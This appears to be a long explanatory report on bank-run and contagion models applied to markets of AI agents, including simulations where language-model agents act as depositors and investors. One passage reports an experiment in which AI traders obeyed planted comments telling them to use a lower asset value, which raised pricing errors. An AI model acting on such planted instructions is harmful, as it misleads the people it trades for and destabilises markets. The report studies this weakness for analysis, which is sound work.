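At a 70% resale value clients leave, and at 90% they stay, although the broker is sound in both cases. The tipping point is just over 87%. Repeating the calculation with other terms shows what else would keep the clients in, if the broker changed one thing at a time:

| Term | In the example | Clients stay at |
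|---|---|---|
| Resale value of the capacity | 70% of cost | about 87% or more |
| Cash held, out of $1,000 | $300 | about $690 or more |
| Refund promised for leaving early | $100 | about $93 or less |
| Value of the capacity at month end | $840 | about $1,014 or more |

The refund is by far the cheapest of these to change. A $93 refund costs a client with a sudden need for cash only $7, compared with $21 under the run-proof $79 contract, and is still low enough that staying pays more on average. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the bank in their model suffers runs in a wider range of conditions when it promises more to people who withdraw early. They also find that the best contract usually leaves some risk of a run, because the early payment helps depositors who need it.

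The broker differs from the simplest global games in two ways. In those games, every departure makes leaving more attractive. Here the first three departures make staying more attractive, because they use up idle cash. Once the broker has run out of money, further departures only reduce what each leaver can expect to get. Goldstein and Pauzner dealt with the second difference in their own model. They showed that there is still exactly one cutoff if the signal errors are evenly spread and the advantage switches only once, from staying to leaving, as departures increase. The broker meets that condition. But their proof that no other kind of equilibrium exists requires a further condition, which the idle cash violates. The 87% figure is therefore the tipping point for clients that use a simple cutoff, as software with a fixed exit rule would.

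The method also needs extreme conditions in which a client's choice is obvious. If the capacity were going to be worth less than $700 at the end of the month, a client should leave regardless of what the others did. If the broker could resell the capacity today for at least about 97% of cost, a client should stay even if the other nine left. A large enough change in computing prices could produce either condition.

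### More precise and faster agents

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a global game to study what changes when AI systems make these decisions. They expect AI to calm markets after small shocks but make serious crises faster and more complete.

They argue in part that AI systems will read conditions more precisely. Greater precision leaves the threshold where it was but makes the change there more abrupt. In the fund, if signals can be off by up to 0.05, the share of active investors leaving rises gradually from none to all as θ falls from 0.62 to 0.52. If signals can be off by only 0.01, the whole change happens between 0.58 and 0.56. An operator watching for a slow build-up of withdrawals would get much less warning.

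But the same precision prevents needless exits when the fund is above the threshold. At θ = 0.59, about a third of the active investors would leave under the less precise signals, and none would leave under the more precise ones. At θ = 0.55, which is below the threshold, the more precise signals would instead increase exits from 72% to 100%.

Speed does move the threshold in their model. A crisis happens when the share of traders who run exceeds the resilience of the system, again called θ. AI traders always get out when they try, while human traders succeed with probability p. If μ is the share of AI traders, c the cost of staying and b the gain when there is no crisis, the threshold is:

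θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and human traders get out 60% of the time. The threshold is 0.30 with no AI traders, 0.40 when half the traders are AI, and 0.50 when all of them are. More resilient systems become vulnerable because more attempts to leave succeed. The threshold rises because fast traders replace slow ones, so making all the traders faster in a market made up only of agents would not raise it further. It would still leave less time for anyone to intervene.

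### Shared data and shared models

All these thresholds depend on the client at the cutoff not knowing how its signal ranks among the others. This no longer holds if every client also reads and trusts the same public forecast, because a client that is less optimistic than the forecast will infer that most of the others are more optimistic than it is. It then has no reason to treat every number of leavers as equally likely, and several different cutoffs can each be an equilibrium.

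Morris and Shin work out when this happens in the Carlsson and van Damme example. If σ is the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public forecast's error, there is a single threshold as long as:

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

With private errors of 0.1, the forecast's error has to be at least about 0.17 to rule out self-fulfilling runs. With private errors of 0.01, it has to be at least about 0.053, more than five times the private error. So a forecast can bring back self-fulfilling runs even when it is much less accurate than what each agent knows privately.

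In the extreme case, all ten of the broker's clients read only one price feed, and Diamond and Dybvig's model applies again. The clients could all leave at a resale value of 90%, where the averaging predicted they would stay, and could all stay at 70%, where it predicted they would leave. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will move markets toward this extreme, because AI systems learn from overlapping data, have similar designs and often buy their market data from the same few vendors.

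*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that the correlation between agents' data feeds can be a misleading measure of this danger. In the paper's example, two depositors each receive good, middling or bad news about a bank. Their news can become more correlated because it is rarer for one to get good news while the other gets bad. But the same change can make it more likely that when one depositor gets middling news, the other gets good news. The depositor with middling news then has less reason to run, so the largest possible run shrinks. A better measure is how likely each agent thinks it is, given its own signal, that the others received the same signal. When that likelihood rises for every signal, larger runs become possible, but so do better outcomes in which fewer agents leave.

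Agents can also act alike because they run on the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When the aim was to match a partner's answer, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When the aim was to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies. Naming a city is very different from withdrawing money, but if clients that are copies of one another tend to leave together, the middle rows of the broker's table become less likely and the simple average becomes less reliable.

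Using different suppliers' models may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's trading that mispricing did not explain. More capable models resembled one another more in this respect, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. If these unexplained parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is:

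(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as agents join. For the seven models, a single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 could not be diversified away. Ten such agents would have a combined variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, so the link with capability needs more evidence.

Ross and colleagues then put three models into a simulated market. When the information about an asset's true value was accurate, prices followed that value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. In a market made up only of AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times their baseline when every trader also received eight comments claiming that the value was overstated by 25% to 30%. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience to planted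 instructions, which is a realistic weakness in agents that read messages from strangers.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a flaw in one underlying model can hit all the agents that depend on it at the same time, and that adding more agents of the same kind does not reduce the risk. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that markets should limit their dependence on any one model beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative. A shared fault is not itself a run, but if it causes some agents to withdraw, they could push the rest past the tipping point.

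### How far to trust the number

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) objects that a run probability derived from a global game is only as credible as the assumptions about what signals people receive, how noisy those signals are and what everyone knows in common. Nobody has measured these things for a market of AI agents. Measuring them should be easier than it is for human depositors, because an operator could in principle ask clients to disclose which feeds and ratings their software reads. The operator would also have to find out about any private sources.

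Prices are a further problem. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that market prices act as public signals and can bring back multiple equilibria. If the broker starts selling capacity and the price drops, every client may see it. Clients on a public blockchain could also watch one another's withdrawals, but the models above assume that everyone decides once, at the same time.

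For the broker, 87% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the tipping point only if its clients form their views separately. If they share a feed, or if nobody knows what they read, 97% is a safer figure to plan around. Above that level, a client should stay even if it expects all the others to leave.

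## Tracing how distrust spreads through a network

In the broker example, the clients only lend. In a larger market, a client that loses its $100 may also owe money to other agents, which then have reason to doubt they will be repaid. The broker may also have lent to other agents. Some of its assets are then loans that might not be repaid, so a tipping point calculated as if those assets were fixed can quickly go out of date.

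### Losses and news

Financial distress can spread from borrower to lender or from lender to borrower. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, distinguishes solvency contagion, in which a borrower defaults and its lender loses money, from liquidity contagion, in which a lender demands its money back and the borrower runs out of cash. A run is liquidity contagion, but losses from defaults can make one more likely.

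*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) gives an example of how losses spread between banks. Each bank has investments worth 12 and has lent 10 to other banks. It owes 10 to depositors and 10 to other banks, which leaves 2 for its owners. If it has lent 2.5 to each of four banks, a single complete default wipes out the 2 and the bank fails, which may bring down another. If it has lent 1 to each of ten banks, it survives one default and the failures stop there. But more partners don't protect a bank if everyone's investments fall together. Once its own investments have dropped from 12 to 10, a loss of 1 is enough to make it fail.

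According to Caccioli, researchers who fitted models like this to real bank networks typically found that defaults alone do little further damage. Losses can also spread before anyone defaults. In a method called DebtRank, a lender marks down a loan by a tenth when the borrower loses a tenth of its own capital. Suppose two agents each have $100 of capital and have lent each other $60. If the first loses $10 elsewhere, the second marks down its loan by $6, which leads the first to mark down its own loan, and so on. The first eventually loses about $15.60 and the second $9.40. If each had lent the other more than $100, the markdowns would have grown every round until one of them failed.

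Debts that form a loop can cause defaults without an initial loss. Jackson and Pernoud describe two banks that each owe the other $1 and have no other assets. If one pays, the other can pay too, but if each waits for the other's dollar, both default. In *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2020), they prove that a network of debts has several possible outcomes only if it contains certain loops. This differs from a run because nobody withdraws early. Such loops are probably rare among today's agents, since Ling and colleagues found that money hardly ever flows back along a payment link.

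News can spread between agents that owe each other nothing. Suppose two brokers of the same size have no dealings with each other. The first holds half its computing capacity with supplier X and half with supplier Y, and the second holds all of it with X. The first broker's assets turn out to be worth $10 less than expected, and nobody knows which supplier's capacity lost value. If the two suppliers' prices are independent and equally uncertain, clients should lower their estimate of the second broker's assets by $10 as well. Yet the second broker may have lost nothing, since the whole shortfall may have come from Y. Jackson and Pernoud call this "guilt by similarity".

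*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* simulates three banks with language models as depositors. News of distress spreads through messages and overlapping groups of depositors. At the second bank, which had fairly close social ties to the first, 40% of depositors withdrew, compared with 6% at the third, which had almost no ties to the first. The third bank also looked safer at the start, so the ties don't explain the whole difference. When the researchers varied the strength of the spillover between banks, the risk of failure jumped at around 0.10 on their scale instead of rising steadily.

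An operator tracing a collapse needs a list of who owes whom to see where losses can spread. To see where doubt can spread, the operator also needs to know which agents read the same feeds and which brokers look alike to their clients. The remedies differ too. A broker that had lost nothing could stop a run by proving it, but proof would not help an agent that had really lost its money.

### When lenders review a borrower

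Anand, Gai and Marsili (2009), in *Financial crises and the evaporation of trust*, combine both kinds of spread in one model, which they built to explain the freeze in lending between banks in 2008. Every loan in the model has the same size. When news about a borrower arrives, all its lenders learn its position and decide whether to leave or stay until their loans mature. Four quantities matter:

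| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ | The number of lenders the borrower owes |
| b | The number of loans the borrower has made to others |
| b₀ | The borrower's cash, measured in loans |
| c | The cost of miscoordination, which is what a lender loses by staying if the borrower fails |

A lender that leaves gets 0. One that stays gains 1 − c if the borrower survives and loses c if it fails, so it should stay if the chance of survival is at least c. The borrower survives if no more than b + b₀ lenders leave. By the same reasoning as for a single broker, a lender at the cutoff treats every number of leavers from 0 to ℓ as equally likely. The borrower survives in b + b₀ + 1 of those ℓ + 1 cases, so lenders leave if:

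c(ℓ + 1) > b + b₀ + 1

Suppose the broker now owes nine agents $100 each. It has lent $100 to each of six other agents and keeps $100 in cash. It also has a computing contract that it cannot sell until the end of the month, when it will be worth $600. The contract does not enter the formula, because it cannot help the broker pay a lender today. The threshold for c is (6 + 1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, so lenders whose cost of miscoordination is 0.6 stay.

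Then three of the broker's six borrowers collapse. The broker still has $1,000 in loans, cash and the contract against debts of $900, so it remains sound. But it can now survive four departures instead of seven, and the threshold drops to (3 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.5. The same nine lenders leave, and the broker fails. Two collapses would have left the threshold at exactly 0.6, and the lenders would have stayed.

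The formula is slightly inaccurate for a lender that is one of the nine, because it has only eight others to consider. Using eight would raise the two thresholds to 0.89 and 0.56, but the decisions would be the same.

When the broker fails, each of its nine lenders loses an asset, which makes that lender's own lenders more likely to leave the next time news about it arrives. The broker's borrowers, by contrast, have one lender fewer in the model, which raises their thresholds and makes their remaining lenders less likely to leave. This understates the risk to borrowers, because whoever winds up a failed agent would normally try to collect what others owe it.

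### Two states of the same market

The rest of the model describes how the network changes over time. On average, each agent takes out one new loan per unit of time, from a randomly chosen partner. Each loan matures at rate λ, so it lasts 1/λ on average. News about each agent arrives at rate ν. An agent fails when its lenders leave, and for no other reason. A new agent with no links then replaces it.

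Without news, an average agent would have 1/λ lenders. If agents fail at rate μ, loans disappear at rate λ + μ and the average falls to 1/(λ + μ). Having fewer loans makes failure more likely, because chance differences between what an agent has lent and what it has borrowed are then larger relative to the totals. The failure rate therefore depends on itself. Anand, Gai and Marsili approximate it as:

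μ ≈ (ν/2) erfc(Z), where Z = [1 − c + b₀(λ + μ)] / √(2(1 + c²)(λ + μ))

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as Z rises from 0.

Suppose the unit of time is a day, loans last 100 days (λ = 0.01), news about each agent arrives twice a day (ν = 2), each agent holds one unit of cash, and c is 0.6. The equation then has three solutions:

| Failure rate μ | An agent fails about once every | Average number of lenders | State |
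|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | Four years | 94 | Dense, stable |
| 0.009 | Four months | 53 | Unstable |
| 0.27 | Four days | 3.6 | Sparse, stable |

In the dense state, agents lend widely and almost none fail. In the sparse state, agents have so few loans that the next piece of news often makes their lenders leave. The middle row is a tipping point between the two. If failures become more frequent than in that row, each failure removes enough loans to cause further failures, and the market moves to the sparse state.

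Solving the equation for other values of c shows the hysteresis. Only the dense state exists when c is below about 0.50, and only the sparse state exists when c is above about 0.62. Between those values either state is possible, and a market stays in the one it is already in. A dense market therefore stays dense as c gradually rises to about 0.62, then collapses. Lowering c to 0.60 does not restore lending, because the sparse state is still stable there, and trust returns only when c falls below about 0.50.

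Cash works in a similar way. At c = 0.6, a dense market can stay dense with one unit of cash per agent, but a collapsed one needs nearly three units per agent to recover. Anand, Gai and Marsili warn that the approximation does not give exact turning points, so these numbers are rough. Their simulations with 1,000 agents show the same pattern of collapse and delayed recovery.

With a single broker, private signals reduced two possible outcomes to one. In a network, the market can still have two outcomes even though each broker has only one. Each group of lenders has a single threshold, but that threshold depends on how many loans the borrower has made, which depends on the state of the whole market.

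Both states can exist only if news is frequent compared with the length of a loan. If loans in the example lasted five days instead of 100, the equation would have one solution for each value of c, and the market would shrink gradually as costs rose. Agents can check a price feed every second, so even a one-day loan is long compared with the time between their updates. A payment for a single request is over before much news can arrive, so in this model too, the danger of a sudden collapse comes from tabs and credit.

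Allen, Babus and Carletti (2010) also find that the length of loans matters. In their model, institutions swap projects to spread risk. Whether the swaps form tight clusters or a looser network affects welfare only when finance is short-term, because a bad signal about future defaults can then make investors refuse to renew their loans, and all the institutions have to liquidate early.

### Trust that reacts to its own fall

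The lenders in that model look at a borrower's position but not at how quickly it is changing. da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014), in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, add this. They give each agent i a single number, hᵢ, for how trustworthy others think it is:

hᵢ = hᵢ,₀ + f h\* kᵢ tanh(h̄ᵢ/h\*) + d × min(0, δhᵢ)

The first term, hᵢ,₀, is the agent's intrinsic trustworthiness, which might reflect its balance sheet. The second is the trustworthiness it gains or loses through its partners, where kᵢ is the number of partners and h̄ᵢ is their average trustworthiness. The constant f sets how much of the partners' trustworthiness carries over, and h\* sets the level at which each partner's effect flattens out. The third term represents panic and multiplies any recent fall in the agent's trustworthiness, δhᵢ, by the panic factor d. Recent rises don't affect this term.

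Suppose f is 1 and h\* is 5, as in the paper's simulations. The broker has an intrinsic trustworthiness of 1 and ten partners that average 5, so its score is 1 + 5 × 10 × tanh(1) = 39. If two partners leave, the first two terms add up to 31. With a panic factor of 0.5, the score dips to 26 before recovering towards 31. With a panic factor of 2, it drops to 16 and then to −14, because other agents react to the first drop as well as to the departures. This calculation assumes that the eight remaining partners stay as trustworthy as before. In the full model their scores would fall too, since they now have a distrusted partner.

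Links depend on trust in turn. At each step, the model picks a pair of agents at random and calculates:

z = exp(αh̄ − β|hᵢ − hⱼ|)

Here h̄ is the network's average trustworthiness, α measures how much general trust helps business, and β measures homophily, the preference for partners with a similar score. If the pair has no link, one forms with probability (r/N) × z/(1 + z), where N is the number of agents and r is their general readiness to deal with one another. If the pair has a link, it breaks with probability 1/(1 + z).

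With 200 agents, α = β = r = 1 and an average score of 1, two equally trusted agents have a 0.37% chance of forming a link and a 27% chance of breaking an existing one. If their scores differ by 2, those chances become 0.13% and 73%. But if the average score rises to 10, a link between equals breaks only about once in 22,000 checks. Widespread trust makes links durable, which keeps trust high. When trust falls, links break more often, which lowers trust further.

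In simulations of 200 agents, the starting state often determined the outcome. Da Gama Batista and colleagues ran each setting 100 times from an empty network and from one with 90% of all possible links. Over a wide range of panic factors and preferences for similarity, the empty network stayed sparse and the other stayed dense. The higher the panic factor, the weaker the preference for similarity needed to keep an initially empty network sparse, and as the factor approached 4, such a network could no longer become dense. Above 4, the score of an agent that loses all its links falls without limit, so the agent can never return.

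They also gradually lowered every agent's intrinsic trustworthiness and then raised it again. On a scale where 1 is roughly the most that partners can add to an agent's score, the network collapsed when intrinsic trustworthiness fell to about −1 and re-formed only when it rose back to about 0. The model thus has the same hysteresis as Anand, Gai and Marsili's, although its lenders do not calculate anything.

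Networks of up to about 100 agents could also switch between the two states with no outside trigger. In one run with 100 agents and a panic factor of 3.9, trust repeatedly built up smoothly and then collapsed abruptly because a few links happened to break at once. The chance of such a switch shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so a collapse in a large network usually needs some outside change, such as worsening conditions. A broker with ten clients has a network small enough that chance alone could cause a collapse, if the model applies to it at all.

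In a third possible state, agents stay connected but distrust one another. This happens when they meet often and trust has little effect on whether they deal with each other. An operator who counts only links or payments could mistake such a market for a healthy one.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Fast reactions and automatic exits are realistic. For example, t54 automatically checks a score before payments. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a more elaborate central system for language-model agents that answer questions together. The system keeps a trust score for each agent and inserts the scores into the other agents' prompts, with instructions to follow the consensus of the most trusted agents. One version updates the scores on only a random 20% of questions, which would correspond to a lower rate of news in the model of Anand, Gai and Marsili. However, these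 scores reflect how useful an agent's answers are, and a drop in a score does not by itself cause further drops.

The panic factor in a market of agents would depend partly on how people write exit rules. A rule to leave when a score has dropped by a tenth within an hour contains a panic term, while a rule to leave when the score drops below 50 does not. Nobody has measured d for deployed agents, so it is unclear which side of the model's boundaries they are on.

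A single trust score is a bigger simplification, because an agent might trust a broker to deliver computing time but not to hold $100. da Gama Batista and colleagues say that a realistic measure would probably have several dimensions, though they expect trusting and distrustful states to coexist in more elaborate models too. Anand, Gai and Marsili also simplify by giving every lender the same c. That may be roughly accurate if the lenders run on the same model, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can verify how far agents in open networks share a model.

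Agents do not seem to choose their partners at random. Zhang (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let 100 language-model agents choose their own collaborators. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted more and more links, and in some cases weaker models ended up at the centre. Caccioli reports that networks with a few large hubs withstand the failure of a random member better than evenly connected networks do, but are more fragile if a hub fails. A simulation that assigns partners at random could therefore make a market of agents look safer than it is, particularly if the hubs are weaker models.

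Some evidence suggests that language models prefer similar partners. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found that similarity was the strongest influence when language models chose links in data from real social networks. But the similarity there was in people's traits, and nobody has shown that agents that handle money prefer counterparties with similar trust scores.

Nagaraj and Lee also drop the assumption of a uniform network. In their account, contagion between agents has a percolation threshold, the point at which the agents that one failure could bring down form a connected cluster large enough for the damage to spread widely. The network's design determines where that threshold lies. Dividing the network into segments or using different kinds of agents can block the spread, but neither removes a weakness that all the agents share.

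Neither trust model has agents that look ahead. A lender in the first reacts to a borrower's present position without considering how its own exit will affect the agents it depends on. *Systemic credit freezes in financial lending networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2021) models banks that anticipate future defaults when they decide whom to lend to. The model excludes coordination failures by design, so freezes come entirely from worsening conditions. A freeze can still begin far from the bank in trouble, while that bank and all its direct partners keep their access to credit. More risk at one bank can even increase total lending if a competitor takes over its customers and becomes safer as a result.

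Even a freeze among apparently healthy agents does not prove that a run occurred. Agents that look ahead might avoid some collapses, for example by spreading their lending before trouble starts, or they might leave sooner because they foresee the cascade.

Later work on the first model does support slow recovery. The 2012 journal version, *Rollover risk, network structure and systemic financial crises* by Anand, Gai and Marsili, attributes it to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the market is in the bad state and knows that everyone else knows it too. In *Rollover risk and endogenous network dynamics* (Fique and Page, 2013), the network forms from the participants' own decisions. Links also carry information, so the network that forms after a crisis depends on the one before it. At intermediate levels of risk appetite, a market that cannot maintain a minimum number of links can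 seize up, and restarting it requires the authorities to make a large cut in their tax-like charge on lending.

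## Testing agents together in simulated runs

The models of tipping points and contagion have to assume how an agent decides when to leave. Researchers have begun to test those assumptions by having groups of AI agents act as investors and depositors in simulated funds and banks. In some simulations the agents never leave a clearly strong institution, but in others they cause a sound bank to fail in most episodes.

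### Agents that learn from experience

The fund with 50 investors, used earlier to calculate a tipping point, comes from one of these experiments. Anand and colleagues had two kinds of AI play its 30 active investors. One was Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and the other was DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

A Q-learning investor starts out knowing nothing about the fund. For each level of the economy's strength, θ, it keeps one estimate of what redeeming pays and another of what staying pays. In each episode it either picks the action with the higher estimate or explores by picking at random. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

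new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

The chance of exploring starts at 100%, falls to 37% after 100,000 episodes and is below 1% when training ends at 500,000. Anand and colleagues repeated the whole training 25 times.

When the return was a guaranteed 2θ per dollar, all 30 investors redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and stayed if it was above. An investor would switch at that point if it expected each of the others to redeem with 50% probability. The global-game threshold for the same fund is 0.57, close to the one the investors reached by trial and error.

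Anand and colleagues then added default risk by having the fund turn each dollar into $2 with probability θ and into nothing otherwise. The average return stayed the same, so an investor that cares only about averages should not have changed its behaviour. But the Q-learning investors now redeemed when θ was below about 0.85, well above the 0.76 bound past which everyone should stay.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays $2 four times out of five, or $1.60 on average, while redeeming always pays $1. An investor with a correct estimate of $1.60 cuts it by a tenth after each default, so five defaults in a row bring it down to 94 cents, and the investor then prefers to redeem. The chance of five defaults in any five episodes is only about one in 3,000, but training is very long. One good result would lift the estimate back to $1.05, but an investor that redeems never sees what staying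 would have paid, and late in training it hardly ever explores. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many investors can become pessimistic together, and each one that leaves reduces what the others get for staying.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. The effect is weaker when the bad outcomes are less severe. When the fund paid 75 cents in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, agents switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower.

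At θ = 0.80, the investors first learned to stay and only later in training drifted back to redeeming. Those that gave less weight to each new result drifted later, and the slowest were still staying when training ended. All of them would have passed a short test. A client agent that keeps learning after deployment could change in the same way, so passing once isn't enough.

### Agents that reason about one another

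Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to DeepSeek R1, using the same prompt and the setting that makes answers most repeatable. The prompt gave the fund's rules and the value of θ. Each investor decided once whether to redeem or stay, with no earlier rounds to learn from and no messages from the others. Default risk had almost no effect on the decisions because the model compared average payoffs. All the investors redeemed when θ was below 0.50, and all stayed when it was above about 0.76.

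Between those bounds, some investors stayed and some redeemed, depending on what they assumed about the others. Those that expected everyone to settle on the best joint outcome stayed. The rest redeemed because they expected the others to play safe, gave each of the others an even chance of leaving, or considered only the worst case. Errors in arithmetic don't explain the split. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others redeem, and the figure in the models' written reasoning averaged 13.6.

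The agents made these different assumptions under identical instructions because nothing in the prompt favoured one over another, so tiny numerical differences between calls could change their reasoning. Anand and colleagues argue in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, that the disagreement reflects the theory, which allows two outcomes in this range.

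Private signals removed the disagreement. When each investor saw θ with its own small error, all of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, then worked out where that cutoff should be. Their actions could still differ because their signals did. In one round at θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed. The theory predicts about 22 redemptions on average at that point, although the overall match across the range of θ was close.

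That result may not carry over to a real market. The prompt told each investor how the signals were drawn, which encourages it to treat the decision as a textbook global game. Anand and colleagues expect agents to disagree more without that information. Even without signals, fewer investors left when the choices were labeled "A" and "B" and the prompt didn't mention a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more cautious when money is mentioned.

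### Fifteen depositors and a bank

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, let agents decide repeatedly. Their test environment, FRAIL, contains three situations:

- In the bank run, 15 depositors with about $1 each decide in every round whether to withdraw, for up to 12 rounds. The bank starts with $1.125 in cash and long-term assets that cost $15.075. Each dollar of assets pays $1.131 at maturity or 85 cents if the bank sells early. Depositors who stay to the end receive $1.114 per dollar.
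- In the debt rollover, a borrower owes eight creditors $1 each, plus interest. Two of the loans first fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose loan is due either collects or extends it by one round. The borrower's first assets mature in round 4.
- In the crowdfunding, 15 backers decide whether to pledge $1 to a project that needs $14. If the project never launches, they get their pledges back.

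The borrower is in a similar position to the research agent that relied on five data suppliers to wait. The crowdfunding project is more like a new credential, which is useful only if enough agents accept it.

Fu and colleagues ran seven language models through each situation five times. All agents in an episode ran on the same model. In the baseline condition, the agents could not communicate or make binding promises, and saw only their own position and the state of the bank, borrower or project at the end of the previous round. Fu and colleagues also tested three ways for agents to commit to staying. The table shows how many of the five baseline episodes succeeded.

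| Model | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All models, out of 35 | 8 | 6 | 27 |

In the simulations, 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt-rollover episodes ended in failure, although the bank and the borrower could have paid everyone if the agents had stayed. With four of the seven models, every bank-run episode ended in failure. Crowdfunding went better, probably because a hesitant backer does no immediate damage to the others.

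No model was steadier than the rest in both arrangements. With DeepSeek, the bank survived every episode, but the borrower failed every time. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank failed every time, but the borrower survived three episodes out of five. An operator therefore can't certify a model as safe in general from its performance in one kind of arrangement.

### How much of the failure comes from FRAIL's design

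Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which coordinated agents would succeed and uncoordinated ones might well fail. The bank's terms imply a tipping point of nine departures out of 15, because the bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass $8.48. Each dollar withdrawn beyond the bank's cash uses up assets that would have paid $1.33 at maturity ($1.131 ÷ 0.85) but cancels a debt of only $1.114.

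The averaging used for the broker predicts that depositors will leave this bank, and most of them did. If a depositor assumes that any number of the others, from zero to 14, is equally likely to leave, staying pays about 90 cents on average and leaving pays just under a dollar. The prediction is only rough because the bank processes at most $3.75 of withdrawals per round, so it cannot fail before round 3 and depositors have some time to watch what the others do.

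Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models on easier and harder versions of the bank. The same calculation applies to each version, assuming they changed only the terms they list.

| Version | Withdrawals the bank can survive, out of $15 | Average from staying | Average from leaving | Episodes survived, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | $11.5 | $1.01 | $1.00 | 3 |
| Main | $8.5 | $0.90 | $1.00 | 1 |
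| Harder | $3.7 | $0.64 | $0.98 | 0 |

The most informative result comes from the easier version, where the bank failed in 17 of 20 episodes even though staying pays slightly more and the bank can survive losing three-quarters of its deposits. These agents were quicker to leave than the averaging justifies. But the advantage of staying is only about a cent, and the four models did not include DeepSeek or MiniMax, which had done best in the main version.

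The borrower is much more fragile than the bank. It has 20 cents in cash and assets that will eventually pay $9.50. If both creditors due in round 1 collect their $1.02 each, the borrower has to sell $2.63 of its assets at 70% of face value to raise the missing $1.84. That leaves $6.87 in assets, just short of the $6.89 it will owe the other six creditors. Any two collections before round 4 have the same effect. This fits the timing of the failures, since 26 of the 29 came before the first assets matured.

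### Exits by chance

In FRAIL, each depositor agent states a probability of withdrawing, from 0% to 100%, and the software then uses that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdraws. A depositor that has withdrawn cannot come back, so small probabilities add up over the rounds. If every depositor states 5% each round, each has a 0.95¹² ≈ 54% chance of remaining after 12 rounds, so on average about 46% will have left even if none becomes more worried.

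| Stated chance of withdrawing, each round | Depositors gone after 12 rounds | Main bank fails by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | Almost never |
| 3% | 31% | 2% of episodes |
| 5% | 46% | 20% of episodes |
| 10% | 72% | 90% of episodes |

A stated 10% chance of withdrawing might mean that a model is mostly inclined to keep its money in the bank. But if that answer is repeated every round in FRAIL, the bank fails nine times out of ten. Withdrawals that happen by chance can also start a real run, because depositors see how much money left in the previous round and their prompt includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of danger.

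Chance alone does not explain the results, however. The average probability stated by baseline depositors rose towards 53% over the rounds, so the agents did react to what was happening. With a steady probability of 5%, the easier bank would fail in fewer than one episode in a hundred, but it failed in 17 of 20.

An agent's stated probability may also differ from what it would do if it had to choose. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed language models irrelevant pictures before an investment decision. Pleasant pictures made them choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed their stated probability that it was good. The finding does not apply directly to FRAIL, because agents in FRAIL state the probability of an action rather than of an outcome, but it suggests comparing stated probabilities with choices. Fu and colleagues list a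 version with direct choices as future work.

### Why some runs stopped partway

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño's simulation of three banks, produced partial runs instead. The first bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits, and the second after losing 40%. These figures come from a single trial with 50 depositors per bank, all played by the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

The simulation's rules may have determined where the runs stopped. Each bank could pay out at most 10% of its initial deposits per round. The regulator seized the first bank once withdrawals passed 25% and the second once they passed 35%. If a bank paid out the maximum every round, withdrawals would rise in steps of 10 percentage points, so the run on the first bank would end at 30% and the run on the second at 40%, exactly the reported totals.

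Many more depositors may have wanted to withdraw than did. Rajan and Ruaño report withdrawal rates of 81% for depositors without insurance and 35% for those with it, both above the first bank's total of 30%. These rates probably count decisions to withdraw, including some that the limit blocked. If so, an operator who looked only at the money paid out would have seen a partial run, even though most uninsured depositors were trying to withdraw.

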